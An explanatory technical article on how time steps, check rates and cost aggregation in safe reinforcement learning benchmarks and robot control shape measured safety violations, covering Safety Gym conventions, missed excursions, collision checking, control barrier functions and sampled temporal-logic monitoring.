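# How Time Steps and Cost Counting Change Measured Safety Violations

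## From continuous motion to a violation count

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, often a simulated robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, a program called the environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase future reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to its actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second requirement, such as staying out of marked areas or clear of fragile objects. Researchers track this requirement with a separate number, the cost, and results tables typically list average cost next to average reward. Readers may naturally take the cost column as a count of safety violations.

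A violation count depends on both the robot's motion and how the software measures it. The robot moves continuously, and the time it spends somewhere unsafe can be measured in seconds. The software checks for this only at separate instants, then adds up the results by some rule. Someone has to choose the interval between checks, how much each check contributes, and the rule for adding them up. With other choices, the same motion gives a different count, sometimes different enough to turn a pass into a fail.

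### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a cost function, separate from the reward, and a limit on it. OpenAI, in its *Safety Gym* announcement, used a self-driving car as the example: reward the agent for getting from A to B fast, and constrain its driving to traffic safety standards. In the form that Ray, Achiam and Amodei used in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the problem is

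$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d .$$

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, T is the last step of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes. The cost budget d is the largest average total cost that still satisfies the constraint. Because the constraint applies to an average, single episodes may exceed d as long as others stay far enough below it. The index t counts steps, and the formula doesn't specify how long a step lasts. That hardly matters in a board game, but a robot's step has a length in seconds that someone has to choose.

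A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. Ray and colleagues argue against this because nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. A penalty that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, and one that is too severe may stop it from learning anything. With a budget, the designer sets the level directly. This argument seems good, but it depends on d having a meaning that the designer can check, and a budget counted in steps has a physical meaning only if the length of a step is also specified.

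### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Many of the field's conventions come from Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues released with their paper. A robot moves about a cluttered arena, and in the Goal task it has to reach a series of target positions. The simplest of the arena's several kinds of obstacle are hazards, circles on the ground that the robot can drive through without slowing down or bouncing off. The only consequence is that the environment returns a cost. Hazards are convenient for studying measurement because registering them more or less often has no direct effect on the robot's motion.

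By default, an episode runs for at most 1,000 environment steps, and the cost at each step is 1 or 0 (these settings are in the source file *engine.py*). In their experiments, Ray and colleagues merged every kind of unsafe interaction into one binary cost and set d to 25. A policy then meets the budget if, on average, it is unsafe at no more than 25 steps in 1,000, which is a cost rate (total cost divided by the number of interaction steps) of 0.025. Ray and colleagues describe d as a hyperparameter, meaning a value that a person picks.

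Safety Gym is now outdated as a benchmark. It relied on mujoco-py, a library that connects Python to the physics simulator MuJoCo and has not been updated since 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor built directly on MuJoCo. It kept the old robots, tasks and measuring conventions, and added new robots and tasks, such as running under a speed limit. Its *Goal* page gives the same cut-off at 1,000 steps, with 8 hazards at the first constrained level and 10 at the second. The default cost is still 1 or 0, according to its *base task* page, and Ji and colleagues compared algorithms at a cost limit of 25.

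Papers from 2026 no longer use the old software, but they still use the old cost limit of 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to every constrained method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *SGPC* (2026), also on eight tasks, uses 25 by default and adds tighter limits of 15 and 5. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) rewrites the Goal tasks so that thousands of copies can run at once on accelerator chips, but keeps the 1,000-step episodes, 8 hazards, binary cost and limit of 25.

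### The stages between the motion and the score

A simulator cannot compute continuous motion, so it advances the robot in small intervals called physics steps. Whoever builds the simulation chooses their length. Shorter steps follow the true motion more closely but take longer to compute. Suppose the physics step is 2 milliseconds.

The policy chooses a command once every several physics steps. The time between two choices is the control step, and its inverse is the control frequency. Safety Gym runs ten physics steps per environment step by default, and Safety-Gymnasium has kept that number. With 2-millisecond physics steps, the policy therefore chooses a command every 20 milliseconds, or at 50 Hz, and the robot carries out that command until the next one.

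An experimenter can lengthen this interval further without changing the environment by using action repeat, which applies each chosen action for several base steps. A base step is one step of the unmodified environment. A repeat of five takes the policy from 50 Hz to 10 Hz. If the policy also doesn't see the observations in between, this is usually called frame skipping. The setting in *engine.py* for the ten physics steps within each base step is also called "frameskip", so a paper that reports "frameskip 10" may mean ten base steps per action or ten physics steps per base step. In Safety Gym, the policy chooses actions ten times less often in the first case than in the second.

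A check is an instant at which the software evaluates the safety condition. Safety Gym returns a cost once per environment step, so without action repeat the check interval equals the control step. The two can differ in other setups. For example, a laboratory could log a robot's position 500 times a second while the policy decides 20 times a second, or run a fast policy and inspect the log only once a second.

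Each check then yields a cost. Lim and Yoo write the rule for hazards as

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \min_i \lVert p_t - h_i \rVert < r_{\text{hazard}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where p_t is the robot's position at step t, h_i is the centre of hazard i and r_hazard is the hazard's radius. In words: the cost is 1 if the distance to the nearest hazard centre is smaller than the radius. The designer could choose a graded cost instead, one that grows with severity. Safety-Gymnasium in fact computes a hazard cost that increases towards the centre, and the default setting then reduces it to 1 or 0, which discards the depth of the intrusion.

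A 1,000-step episode produces 1,000 of these numbers, and an aggregation rule combines them into one score. The formula above uses a plain sum. The formal definitions in Ji and colleagues and in *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark that builds on Safety Gym, discount later costs, so that a cost counts for less the later it occurs. Lim and Yoo point out that many tasks nevertheless state their limit as an undiscounted sum over the episode, and that the limit and the score have to be on the same scale. A sum also does not reflect the order in which costs occur. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) illustrates this with a drawing of two paths that have similar total cost, although one has much longer runs of consecutive unsafe steps.

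The last stage compares the cost with the budget, and a small difference in cost can change how agents rank. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, regardless of reward. Ji and colleagues report results for the Point robot in the first constrained Goal task, expressing cost as a multiple of the limit and reward as a fraction of what an unconstrained algorithm earns. Constrained Policy Optimization, which is designed to satisfy the constraint at every policy update, reached a reward of 0.78 at a cost of 1.10. TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable penalty, reached 0.72 at 0.91. In steps, the costs are 27.5 and 22.75. The two algorithms differ by fewer than five steps in a thousand, but the rule of Ray and colleagues ranks TRPO-Lagrangian higher despite its lower reward.

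### One hazard at two check rates

Take a robot small enough to treat as a point, driving at a steady 1 m/s straight across a hazard 0.4 m wide. It is unsafe for 0.4 seconds. If D is the time in the unsafe state and Δ the check interval, the number of unsafe steps is about

$$N \approx \frac{D}{\Delta}.$$

At 50 Hz, the checks are 0.02 seconds apart and the crossing counts as 20 unsafe steps. At 10 Hz, it counts as 4. Either figure can shift by one if checks land exactly on the hazard's edge. Counting excursions, meaning unbroken stretches of time in an unsafe state, gives one in both cases and at any other rate that catches the crossing.

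Now let the robot cross two such hazards in an episode of 20 seconds.

| | Checks at 50 Hz | Checks at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the episode | 1,000 | 200 |
| Time inside hazards | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Unsafe steps (summed binary cost) | 40 | 8 |
| Against a budget of 25 | over | under |
| Cost rate | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Excursions | 2 | 2 |

The robot drove the same path in both columns, but its summed cost is within the budget in one and over it in the other. The cost rate and the number of excursions are the same in both.

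The table keeps the episode at 20 seconds. Safety Gym instead fixes the number of steps, and 1,000 steps last 20 seconds at 50 Hz but 100 seconds at 10 Hz. A robot that kept crossing hazards at the same pace would cross ten of them in the 10 Hz episode and spend 4 seconds inside them, compared with 0.8 seconds in the 50 Hz episode. Both episodes would count 40 unsafe steps, so a cost of 40 is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the length of a step and the length of an episode.

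### Changed behaviour and changed measurement

The two columns of the table differ only in their checks, but in experiments, slowing the control loop usually slows the checks too. A policy that decides at 10 Hz holds each command for 0.1 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 10 cm, compared with 2 cm at 50 Hz. The robot reacts later and may enter a hazard that a faster policy would have steered around. If it does, it spends more time inside hazards, and a good measurement should show that. But the same change cuts the number of checks per second to a fifth, so the summed cost can fall even though the robot spends more time in hazards.

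Changing the control step changes how the robot moves, while changing the check interval or the aggregation, with the same policy, changes only the measurement. One way to tell these effects apart is to store the robot's position at every physics step and compute the scores from the file afterwards. Any difference between scores computed from the same file comes from the measurement. If the robot's path differs between two files, its behaviour changed, and comparing them fairly requires scoring both by the same rule.

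Action repeat often changes both the motion and the violation count. With a repeat of five, the policy chooses an action only once every five steps, which changes the motion. The code that performs the repeat also receives five costs per decision, and if it passes on only the last one, the score leaves out four of every five checks.

The check rate affects only the measurement of a finished policy, but during training it can also affect the policy itself, because the agent learns from the measured cost. The Lagrangian methods that Ray and colleagues tested subtract a penalty from the objective, equal to λ times the excess of the cost over the budget d, and they raise λ for as long as the measured cost stays above d. With checks at 50 Hz and a budget of 25, λ keeps rising until the robot spends no more than about half a second per episode inside hazards. If the checks drop to 10 Hz over the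 same 20 seconds and the budget stays at 25, λ stops rising at two and a half seconds, so training helps produce a different policy, one that is allowed five times as long in the hazards.

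## What is missed between two checks

For a finished run whose exact motion was recorded, the check interval Δ affects only the measurement. If the interval is long, the checks can miss an entire excursion because the robot can enter and leave the unsafe area between two of them. The measured total unsafe time is still correct on average at any check interval, but a score for whether any violation occurred can err only by marking an unsafe run as safe.

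### The chance of catching a short excursion

Let an excursion last D seconds, and assume that its timing is random relative to the checks: the wait from its start to the next check is equally likely to be anything between 0 and Δ. The check lands inside the excursion if the wait is shorter than D. When D is at least Δ, that always happens. When D is shorter, it happens for a fraction D/Δ of the possible waits. The probability of catching the excursion is therefore

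$$P(\text{caught}) = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{\Delta}\right).$$

With random timing, the earlier approximation N ≈ D/Δ for the number of unsafe checks is exact on average. An excursion that lasts 2.3 check intervals, for instance, contains three checks with probability 0.3 and two otherwise. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[N\Delta] = D .$$

The number of unsafe checks multiplied by the check interval is therefore an unbiased estimate of unsafe time. A single estimate may be too high or too low, but the average of many estimates approaches the true value. This also holds for an episode with several excursions, because the average estimates for each excursion add up to the average for the episode.

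If checks occur every 0.1 s, an excursion lasting 0.03 s has a 0.3 probability of being caught. On average, three of ten independent excursions are caught. Counting each catch as 0.1 s gives a total of 0.3 s, which matches the true total. The estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 s, but it has no systematic error.

The yes-or-no score undercounts episodes with violations, because checks can miss a brief excursion but exact readings never show a violation that did not happen. Suppose each of ten excursions has a 30% chance of being caught. If they occur in ten different episodes, all ten episodes contain a violation, but the log shows three on average. If all ten occur in the same episode, the log shows at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The score is therefore fairly reliable for policies that are unsafe all the time and worst for policies that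 are unsafe rarely and briefly, which are the ones a safety researcher most wants to tell apart. A count of excursions can also be too low because, if the robot leaves a hazard and returns in less than Δ, there may be no check in the gap, and the log shows one long excursion instead of two.

Some missed excursions are harmless. If a robot moving at 1 m/s clips the edge of a round hazard 0.4 m wide and is inside for 0.03 s, it gets only about half a millimetre deep. But in the same 0.03 s it could pass through a wall 3 cm thick.

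The formula assumes random timing, which is not always safe. A walking robot might lean past a limit once per stride, with strides of exactly 0.5 s. At 10 checks per second, every stride meets the checks at the same phase, so the log catches either all of the excursions or none. Optimisation can also break the assumption. *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance* (2023) describes a trajectory optimiser that had to steer a vehicle past a thin wall with as little control effort as possible. With collision conditions only at separate instants, it returned a trajectory straight through the wall, which can happen even when the optimiser starts from a path around the obstacle. When the wall was too wide to jump in one step, the trajectory went around it but cut the corner. Conditions on the continuous motion prevented both failures. A reinforcement learning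 policy also learns from costs at separate instants, so training might push its excursions into the gaps between checks, making the true catch rate lower than D/Δ.

### When two readings rule out a violation

Often the software can record a distance as well as a yes or no. The signed distance to the unsafe set is positive outside the set, zero on its boundary and negative inside. Suppose it changes by at most L metres per second, and two neighbouring checks read a and b. At a time u after the first check, the signed distance s is at least a − Lu, because it cannot have fallen faster than L. It is also at least b − L(Δ − u), because it has to get back to b in the time that remains. The larger of these two bounds is at least as large as their average, and u drops out of the average:

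$$s \;\ge\; \frac{a + b - L\Delta}{2}.$$

If a + b is greater than LΔ, there was no violation between the two checks.

For a robot that drives at no more than 1 m/s among fixed hazards, L is 1 m/s. With checks at 10 Hz, LΔ is 10 cm. Readings of 6 cm and 5 cm rule out a violation because they add up to more than 10 cm. Readings of 4 cm and 5 cm allow an intrusion up to half a centimetre deep, though the robot may well have driven past without one. At 50 Hz, LΔ is 2 cm, and either pair of readings rules out a violation. Moving obstacles increase the total that the readings must exceed. If a pedestrian can walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, L is 2.5 m/s, and the two readings at 10 Hz have to add up to more than 25 cm. A log of binary costs doesn't record these distances. Two zeros in a row show only that a and b were not negative, so an intrusion of up to LΔ/2 is still possible.

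Roboticists have long worked on tests of this kind. *Exact Collision Checking of Robot Paths* (Schwarzer, Saha and Latombe, 2002) presents an early one. *Continuous Collision Checking* (Lamiraux, 2019) describes a procedure that works with time intervals. For each pair of bodies, it computes their distance at one moment and an upper bound on how fast any point of one body can move relative to the other. Dividing the distance by that bound gives a period during which the two cannot touch.

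Lee and Kim (2025), in *ART-TEB*, build the two-reading condition into a path planner for wheeled robots. They enclose the robot in a circle of radius R and bound its motion between two poses by the distance travelled plus R times the angle turned. If this bound is smaller than the sum of the clearances at the two ends, the planner accepts the segment. Otherwise it inserts a pose halfway and tests each half. The planner therefore checks densely near obstacles and sparsely in the open, which takes less computation than a fine grid everywhere. It stops dividing segments below a preset length, so the guarantee doesn't cover a very short segment that still fails the test.

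A designer can also choose one spacing for the whole problem, as *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) does for robot arms. It derives a grid resolution from the known sizes of the obstacles and the gaps between them, so that no point of the arm can pass over an obstacle or skip a narrow passage between neighboring grid points. For time steps, the same idea requires Δ to be shorter than the thinnest wall's thickness divided by the robot's top speed. At least one check then happens inside the wall whenever the robot goes straight through it, but the robot could still cut across a corner between checks.

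### Random motion between readings

All of this depends on a known limit L, but some disturbances are better described by a model without one. One such model is Brownian motion, a path driven by continual random pushes, such as the sideways drift of a drone in gusty air. Over t seconds its displacement has a standard deviation of σ√t, where σ is measured in metres per root second. Its typical average speed over that time is therefore about σ/√t, which grows without limit as t shrinks. This means that no pair of readings can rule out a crossing between them, but we can calculate how likely one is.

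Put the boundary at 0 and let the two readings be a and b, both on the safe side. Take any path from a to b that touches the boundary in between, and mirror the part after the first touch. The mirrored path ends at −b and is just as likely as the original. Every path from a to −b has to pass through 0, so each one is the mirror image of exactly one path that touched the boundary and returned. The chance of a hidden crossing is therefore the probability density of arriving at −b divided by that of arriving at b:

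$$P(\text{hidden crossing}) = \frac{e^{-(a+b)^2/(2\sigma^2\Delta)}}{e^{-(a-b)^2/(2\sigma^2\Delta)}} = \exp\left(-\frac{2ab}{\sigma^2\Delta}\right).$$

With two readings of 0.1 m, σ = 0.3 m per root second and Δ = 0.1 s, the chance of a hidden crossing is about 11%. It is 57% if both readings are 0.05 m, and about 0.01% if both are 0.2 m. The risk also builds up over a run. Almost Sure's *Discrete Barrier Approximations* (2023), an article on a mathematics blog, combines the intervals by multiplying the chances of no crossing. Over eleven readings of 0.1 m, which have ten gaps, the chance of at least one hidden crossing is 68%, even though every reading is safe. The formula still holds if the path has a steady drift, as Almost Sure notes, but using it requires knowing σ.

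There is a simpler correction for when only the overall frequency of violations matters. By the time a check first finds the path on the unsafe side, the path is usually some way past the boundary. For small Δ, the average overshoot approaches

$$\beta\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}, \qquad \beta = -\frac{\zeta(1/2)}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.5826,$$

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Separate checks thus behave roughly like continuous observation of a boundary that lies further away by this amount. To compensate, one moves the boundary in the software towards the safe side by about 0.58σ√Δ. Broadie, Glasserman and Kou published this correction in 1997 for barrier options, financial contracts whose payout depends on whether a price reaches a set level. For the drone, the shift is 5.5 cm at 10 Hz and 2.5 cm at 50 Hz. It corrects the proportion of runs that count as violations, but it cannot identify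 the runs that had a hidden crossing, and some runs that came close and stayed safe will now count as violations.

Without the shift, checking more often reduces the error in the probability of a crossing only in proportion to √Δ, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many checks. Almost Sure tested this on a million simulated paths that had roughly an even chance of reaching the barrier. By the shifted-barrier approximation, ten checks per path in that test would underestimate the probability of a crossing by about 11 percentage points, and a hundred checks would underestimate it by almost 4. When the article repeated the test with the shift, the remaining error shrank in proportion to Δ.

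The shift appears robust within finance. *A matched asymptotic expansions approach to continuity corrections for discretely sampled options* derives it for a wide variety of cases, and *Continuity correction for barrier options in jump-diffusion models* (2010) finds that it stays the same when the price also jumps. Wong, in *Precise—Then Even More Precise*, calls it one of the most widely used results of its kind and adds a higher-order term. Whether it suits a robot depends on the time scale. Over a few milliseconds, a robot's mass keeps its path smooth, so the LΔ margin is the better tool. The Brownian formulas make sense when the disturbance changes direction many times between two checks.

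### Why the number of crossings diverges

The earlier example of a robot driving straight through a hazard gave one excursion at every check rate that caught it. Brownian motion shows how badly such a count can behave. Start a Brownian path exactly on the boundary and check it every Δ seconds for T seconds. The probability that checks k and k + 1 find it on opposite sides is about 1/(π√k). Adding these up over T/Δ checks gives the average number of observed crossings:

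$$\mathbb{E}[\text{crossings}] \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\Delta}} .$$

Over 20 seconds, that comes to about 20 crossings with checks every 20 milliseconds, 64 with checks every 2 milliseconds and 200 with checks every 0.2 milliseconds. The count grows without limit as Δ shrinks, because the path wiggles on every scale and more frequent checks pick up smaller wiggles across the boundary. A smaller σ does not reduce the count, since σ does not appear in the formula. The estimate of unsafe time does not grow in this way, because the extra excursions are so short that they add almost nothing. Each check has an even chance of finding the path on the unsafe side, so the average estimate is 10 seconds at all three rates. For any single path, the estimate converges to the true unsafe time as Δ shrinks.

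A real robot crosses a boundary a finite number of times, so the count stops changing once Δ is shorter than every excursion and every safe gap between them. Sensor noise can instead make the count keep rising as Δ shrinks. If a robot stands still on the edge of a hazard and each reading has its own independent error, each check is equally likely to place it inside or outside, and about half of all neighbouring pairs of checks disagree. Over 20 seconds, that produces about 500 false crossings at 50 Hz and 5,000 at 500 Hz. A count of excursions therefore needs a minimum depth or duration.

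### Collision checks in motion planning

The same gap arises in motion planning, before the robot moves. A motion planner searches for a path past the obstacles, usually by joining many short pieces called edges, and checks each edge for collisions. Recent planners still mostly check separate points along the edge. *pRRTC* (2025), which runs on graphics processors, tests configurations of the robot along each edge at a chosen resolution and accepts the edge if none of them collides. *MR. POP* (2026), a planner for several robots at once, also splits each edge into checkpoints. Separate checks are used for speed, because collision checking takes up most of the computing time in planners like these.

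*A Method for Multi-Robot Asynchronous Trajectory Execution in MoveIt2* (2023) extends MoveIt, a widely used planning package, so that several arms can move at once. The method's first version compared two arms only at the times stored in one arm's trajectory, so it missed some collisions. The next version lets users adjust the time step to trade speed against safety, but it still cannot detect a collision that occurs between two steps.

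Continuous collision detection tests the whole motion instead. One approach constructs the swept volume, which is all the space the robot passes through, and tests whether an obstacle touches it. *Fast Swept-Volume Distance for Robust Collision Detection* gives the example of a triangle that is clear of an obstacle at both query times but hits it in between, which only the swept volume reveals. According to *Hardware-Accelerated Ray Tracing for Discrete and Continuous Collision Detection on GPUs* (2024), some precise methods need seconds to minutes to compute a single swept volume, too long for a robot that has to replan as it moves. Conservative advancement avoids constructing the swept volume. It uses a bound on the robot's motion to calculate how far ahead in time the test can safely jump, then repeats this from the new position.

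Separate checks can miss many collisions in tight spaces. In *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planned robot-arm motions among bookshelves, around tables and inside a cage, with 100 trials per task. The paths from the RRT-Connect planner had passed its separate checks, but continuous validation found collisions in 53% of trials for picking an object from a table and 93% for the cage, even without sensor noise. Chen and colleagues then moved the intermediate points of each path, using a neural network that predicts the distance to the swept volume, and this cut the collision rates to 5% and 42%. The gap between checks may not explain all of the original failures, because Chen and colleagues judged the paths against the complete obstacle geometry, which can differ from the obstacle model that the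 planner used.

In an experiment in *ColNav* (Sudha, Hatledal and Coates, 2026), a good model of where other vehicles might go did more to prevent missed collisions than closing the gaps between checks. ColNav treats time as a third dimension, so each moving object becomes a tube, and a single query can find any collision in the next few seconds by testing whether two tubes intersect. Sudha and colleagues drove a simulated vehicle along a fixed path, so that the motion was the same for every checker, while other vehicles crossed at two to three times its speed. A swept-volume checker that assumed constant uncertainty about the other vehicles missed 12% of collisions even at its widest safety band. A checker that made separate checks missed almost none once its band grew with the time ahead, and ColNav also missed almost none.

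The gap mattered more when the checkers steered the vehicle and the other vehicles were turning. With the same growing bands, the vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 15% of trials with separate checks and 55% with the tubes. With a noisier sensor, the figures were 30% and 60%. Each setting had only 20 trials. The vehicle also behaved differently under each checker, so these figures reflect driving as well as detection. The tubes took 22 milliseconds per planning round, compared with 2 for the separate checks.

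### Constraints between the nodes of a controller

In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly computes the best motion for the next few seconds, carries out the first part and then computes again. The computation divides this period into a grid of instants called nodes and usually enforces limits, such as a minimum distance, only at the nodes. The solution may break a limit between nodes, which engineers call inter-sample constraint violation. As with the thin wall, optimisation makes such violations more likely, because a limit usually rules out a faster or more efficient motion that becomes available if the limit is crossed between nodes. *Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft Landing Trajectory Planning with Runway Alignment* (2024) reports that for an aircraft's roll and pitch angles, violations between nodes can lead to highly erratic motion.

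The obvious remedy is to look for violations after solving and add nodes where they occur. A more elegant one adds up the violation over time. Let g be a quantity that is positive only while the limit is broken. In its simplest form, the accumulated violation is

$$y(t) = \int_0^t \max\bigl(0,\, g(s)\bigr)\, ds .$$

This number can never decrease. If it is the same at two neighbouring nodes, g was never positive between them, so a condition at the nodes covers the whole interval. The aircraft planner uses such a condition. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) does too, planning the motion of several interacting agents and giving each its own accumulated violation.

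In practice, the solver allows a small tolerance. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) calculates how far the limit can be exceeded at any moment under a given tolerance. A designer can then tighten the limit by that amount, and the solution will respect the original limit throughout, even on a sparse grid. A computer also has to evaluate the integral in small steps, so the gap between checks shrinks only to the length of those steps. *A novel trajectory optimization algorithm for continuous-time model predictive control* (2023) instead presents an algorithm that selects a fixed number of instants so that meeting the constraints there implies meeting them at all times. This method works only for problems with certain convexity properties, so it applies to fewer problems than the integral does.

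### What a monitor can infer from samples

Some safety requirements involve deadlines or an order of events, for example "whenever a person comes within a metre, the robot stops within half a second". Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for such requirements, and Metric Temporal Logic is the one that can express durations. A program can check a recorded run against a formula, but the formula is about continuous time, while the recording consists of samples.

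Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, gave conditions under which the samples are enough to show that the whole signal satisfies a formula. The signal must obey a restriction on how it changes between samples, and the samples must satisfy the formula robustly, meaning with some room to spare. Their *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number that measures this room. The LΔ margin is a simple case of the same idea. For the requirement "the distance to the hazard always stays positive", the room to spare is the smallest reading in the log. If that is more than LΔ/2, any two neighbouring readings add up to more than LΔ, so the requirement also holds between the checks.

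The result depends on what the monitor assumes the signal does between samples. *Temporal Logic Robustness for General Signal Classes* finds that the method of reconstructing a signal from its samples affects the computed robustness enough to make the difference between successful control and a crash. For the earlier readings of 4 cm and 5 cm, a monitor that draws a straight line between them gets a smallest distance of 4 cm, while one that allows for every motion up to 1 m/s gets −0.5 cm.

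Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, worked with signals that are only true or false. These signals have no distance to provide a margin, so the condition concerns duration. A behaviour is "non-Berkeley" for δ if every stretch between two changes contains a closed interval of length δ. If the check interval is no longer than δ, a check lands in every stretch, which is the case D ≥ Δ from the start of this section. A Brownian path at a boundary fails the condition for every δ. Furia and Rossi prove their main results for flat formulas, which do not nest temporal operators, and they have to adjust the formula when moving from continuous time to samples. Their verification method can also end without an answer.

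A runtime monitor checks such a requirement while the system is running. Many monitors run on a timer, and read the state and evaluate the requirement once per period. The catch formula applies directly to these monitors, with the timer period as Δ. A busy computer may run the monitor late, and if the delay can be as long as J, two consecutive readings may be Δ + J apart. The monitor is then certain to catch an excursion only if it lasts at least that long.

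Deadlines show why the formula needs adjusting. Suppose the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 s, first detects a person within a metre at one reading, and first detects the robot at rest five readings later. The person may have crossed the line up to 0.1 s before the first of these readings, and the robot may have stopped up to 0.1 s before the last. The true response time is therefore between 0.4 and 0.6 s, and the log doesn't show whether the robot met a 0.5 s deadline. To guarantee from the samples alone that the deadline was met, the monitor has to require a stop within four readings, which means rejecting some robots that were fast enough. A monitor that runs whenever the state changes can record both times directly, provided that the sensors register the changes as they happen.

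## How the control frequency changes what the system does

With a longer control step, the policy reacts later, which makes it harder to stay out of hazards. But a policy that decides very often can be harder to train. Slowing the control loop can therefore make a trained robot safer or less safe, depending on which effect is larger.

### Reaction distance

Suppose a robot drives at speed v and an obstacle comes into view just after the policy has chosen a command. The robot keeps going until the next decision and covers vΔ, where Δ is now the control step. It then brakes with deceleration a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot needs in total

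$$\text{stopping distance} = v\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels up to 3 cm before its next control step at 50 Hz, and up to 15 cm at 10 Hz. If it then brakes at 3 m/s², it travels another 37.5 cm at either frequency, so the worst-case totals are 40.5 cm and 52.5 cm. If obstacles appear at random moments, the robot waits half a step on average, which halves the distance it travels before braking. Any delay in sensing or computing adds distance in the same way as a longer step.

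Going from 50 Hz to 500 Hz would shorten the stopping distance by only another 2.7 cm, because braking takes up most of it. A policy that acts less often can compensate by driving more slowly. If the robot sees obstacles 50 cm ahead, it can stop in time from 1.67 m/s at 50 Hz and from 1.46 m/s at 10 Hz. A policy trained under a safety constraint may learn to do this, and the longer step then lowers its reward instead of increasing its time in hazards.

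### Guarantees that fail when the command is held

Some controllers come with a proof that the robot never enters the unsafe set. Many of these proofs use a control barrier function, a function of the state that marks the boundary of the safe set, together with a limit on how fast the state may approach that boundary. Let s be the distance to the edge of a hazard, and let the controller set the robot's speed directly. A simple rule is

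$$\frac{ds}{dt} \ge -\alpha s,$$

which limits the approach speed to α times the remaining distance. With α = 15 per second, the robot may drive at 1.5 m/s when it is 10 cm away and at 0.75 m/s when it is 5 cm away. If the controller updates the speed continuously, s shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

A digital controller reads s, picks a speed and holds it for the whole step. If the robot drives as fast as the rule allows, the distance after one step is

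$$s_{k+1} = (1 - \alpha\Delta)\, s_k .$$

At 50 Hz, αΔ is 0.3, and a robot that starts 10 cm from the hazard ends the step 7 cm from it. At 10 Hz, αΔ is 1.5. The robot covers 15 cm and ends the step 5 cm inside the hazard, although it obeyed the rule when the controller read the distance. With this α, the controller has to run at 15 Hz or more to keep the robot out.

### The margin that restores the guarantee

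Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, restored the guarantee by making the rule stricter:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} \ge -\alpha s + \nu .$$

The controller only has to satisfy this condition at the start of each step. The margin ν is an upper bound on the error that can build up before the next step. It also reduces the space the system can use, because the controller forbids any further approach once the system is ν/α from the boundary. Breeden and colleagues call this distance the physical margin.

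The required margin ν depends on how tightly one bounds the error. A crude bound assumes that the state may change at its top rate for the whole step. For the robot above, with top speed v, this gives ν = αvΔ and a physical margin of vΔ, which is the reaction distance. For a tighter bound, one can predict the distance at the end of the step from its current rate of change and allow only for the prediction error. If the second derivative of the distance is at most M, that error is at most MΔ²/2. In the example, the speed is constant within each step and M is zero, so the robot may approach at any speed up to s/Δ, or 1 m/s from 10 cm away at 10 Hz.

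Breeden and colleagues calculated the physical margins for a simulated vehicle with a top speed of 5 units per second, steering around a forbidden zone with a radius of 10 units. The values below are the smallest margins each method allows.

| Time step | Earlier method | Bound on the rate of change | Bound on the second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 s | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
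| 0.001 s | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The earlier method contains a term that grows exponentially with the time step, which makes it useless here at 10 Hz. The margin of 0.54 is close to the 0.5 units the vehicle can cover in one 0.1-second step. With the bound on the second derivative, making the step one-tenth as long reduces the margin to one-hundredth of its size.

An oversized margin can stop the robot from completing its task, even though it doesn't cause violations. Breeden and colleagues simulated seven variants of these conditions with a step of 0.1 s, and the vehicle turned away from its target under three of them. When they added a second obstacle that left a corridor 0.3 units wide, only the two variants that bound the second derivative got the vehicle through. All seven variants guarantee safety, so counting violations would not distinguish them.

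*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) handles the held command by putting a condition on the change in the safety function over a whole step and adding a buffer for the motion between samples, so the guarantee covers all times. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts small violations. It proves that the state stays in a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding the command is small enough, and relies on fast sampling to keep that error small. A binary cost would still count these small violations.

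Some controllers count a state as safe if a backup controller, such as one that brakes hard, could still bring the robot to safety from there. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that this set of safe states must be redefined when the backup controller also holds its command between updates.

### The Implicit Safe Set Algorithm

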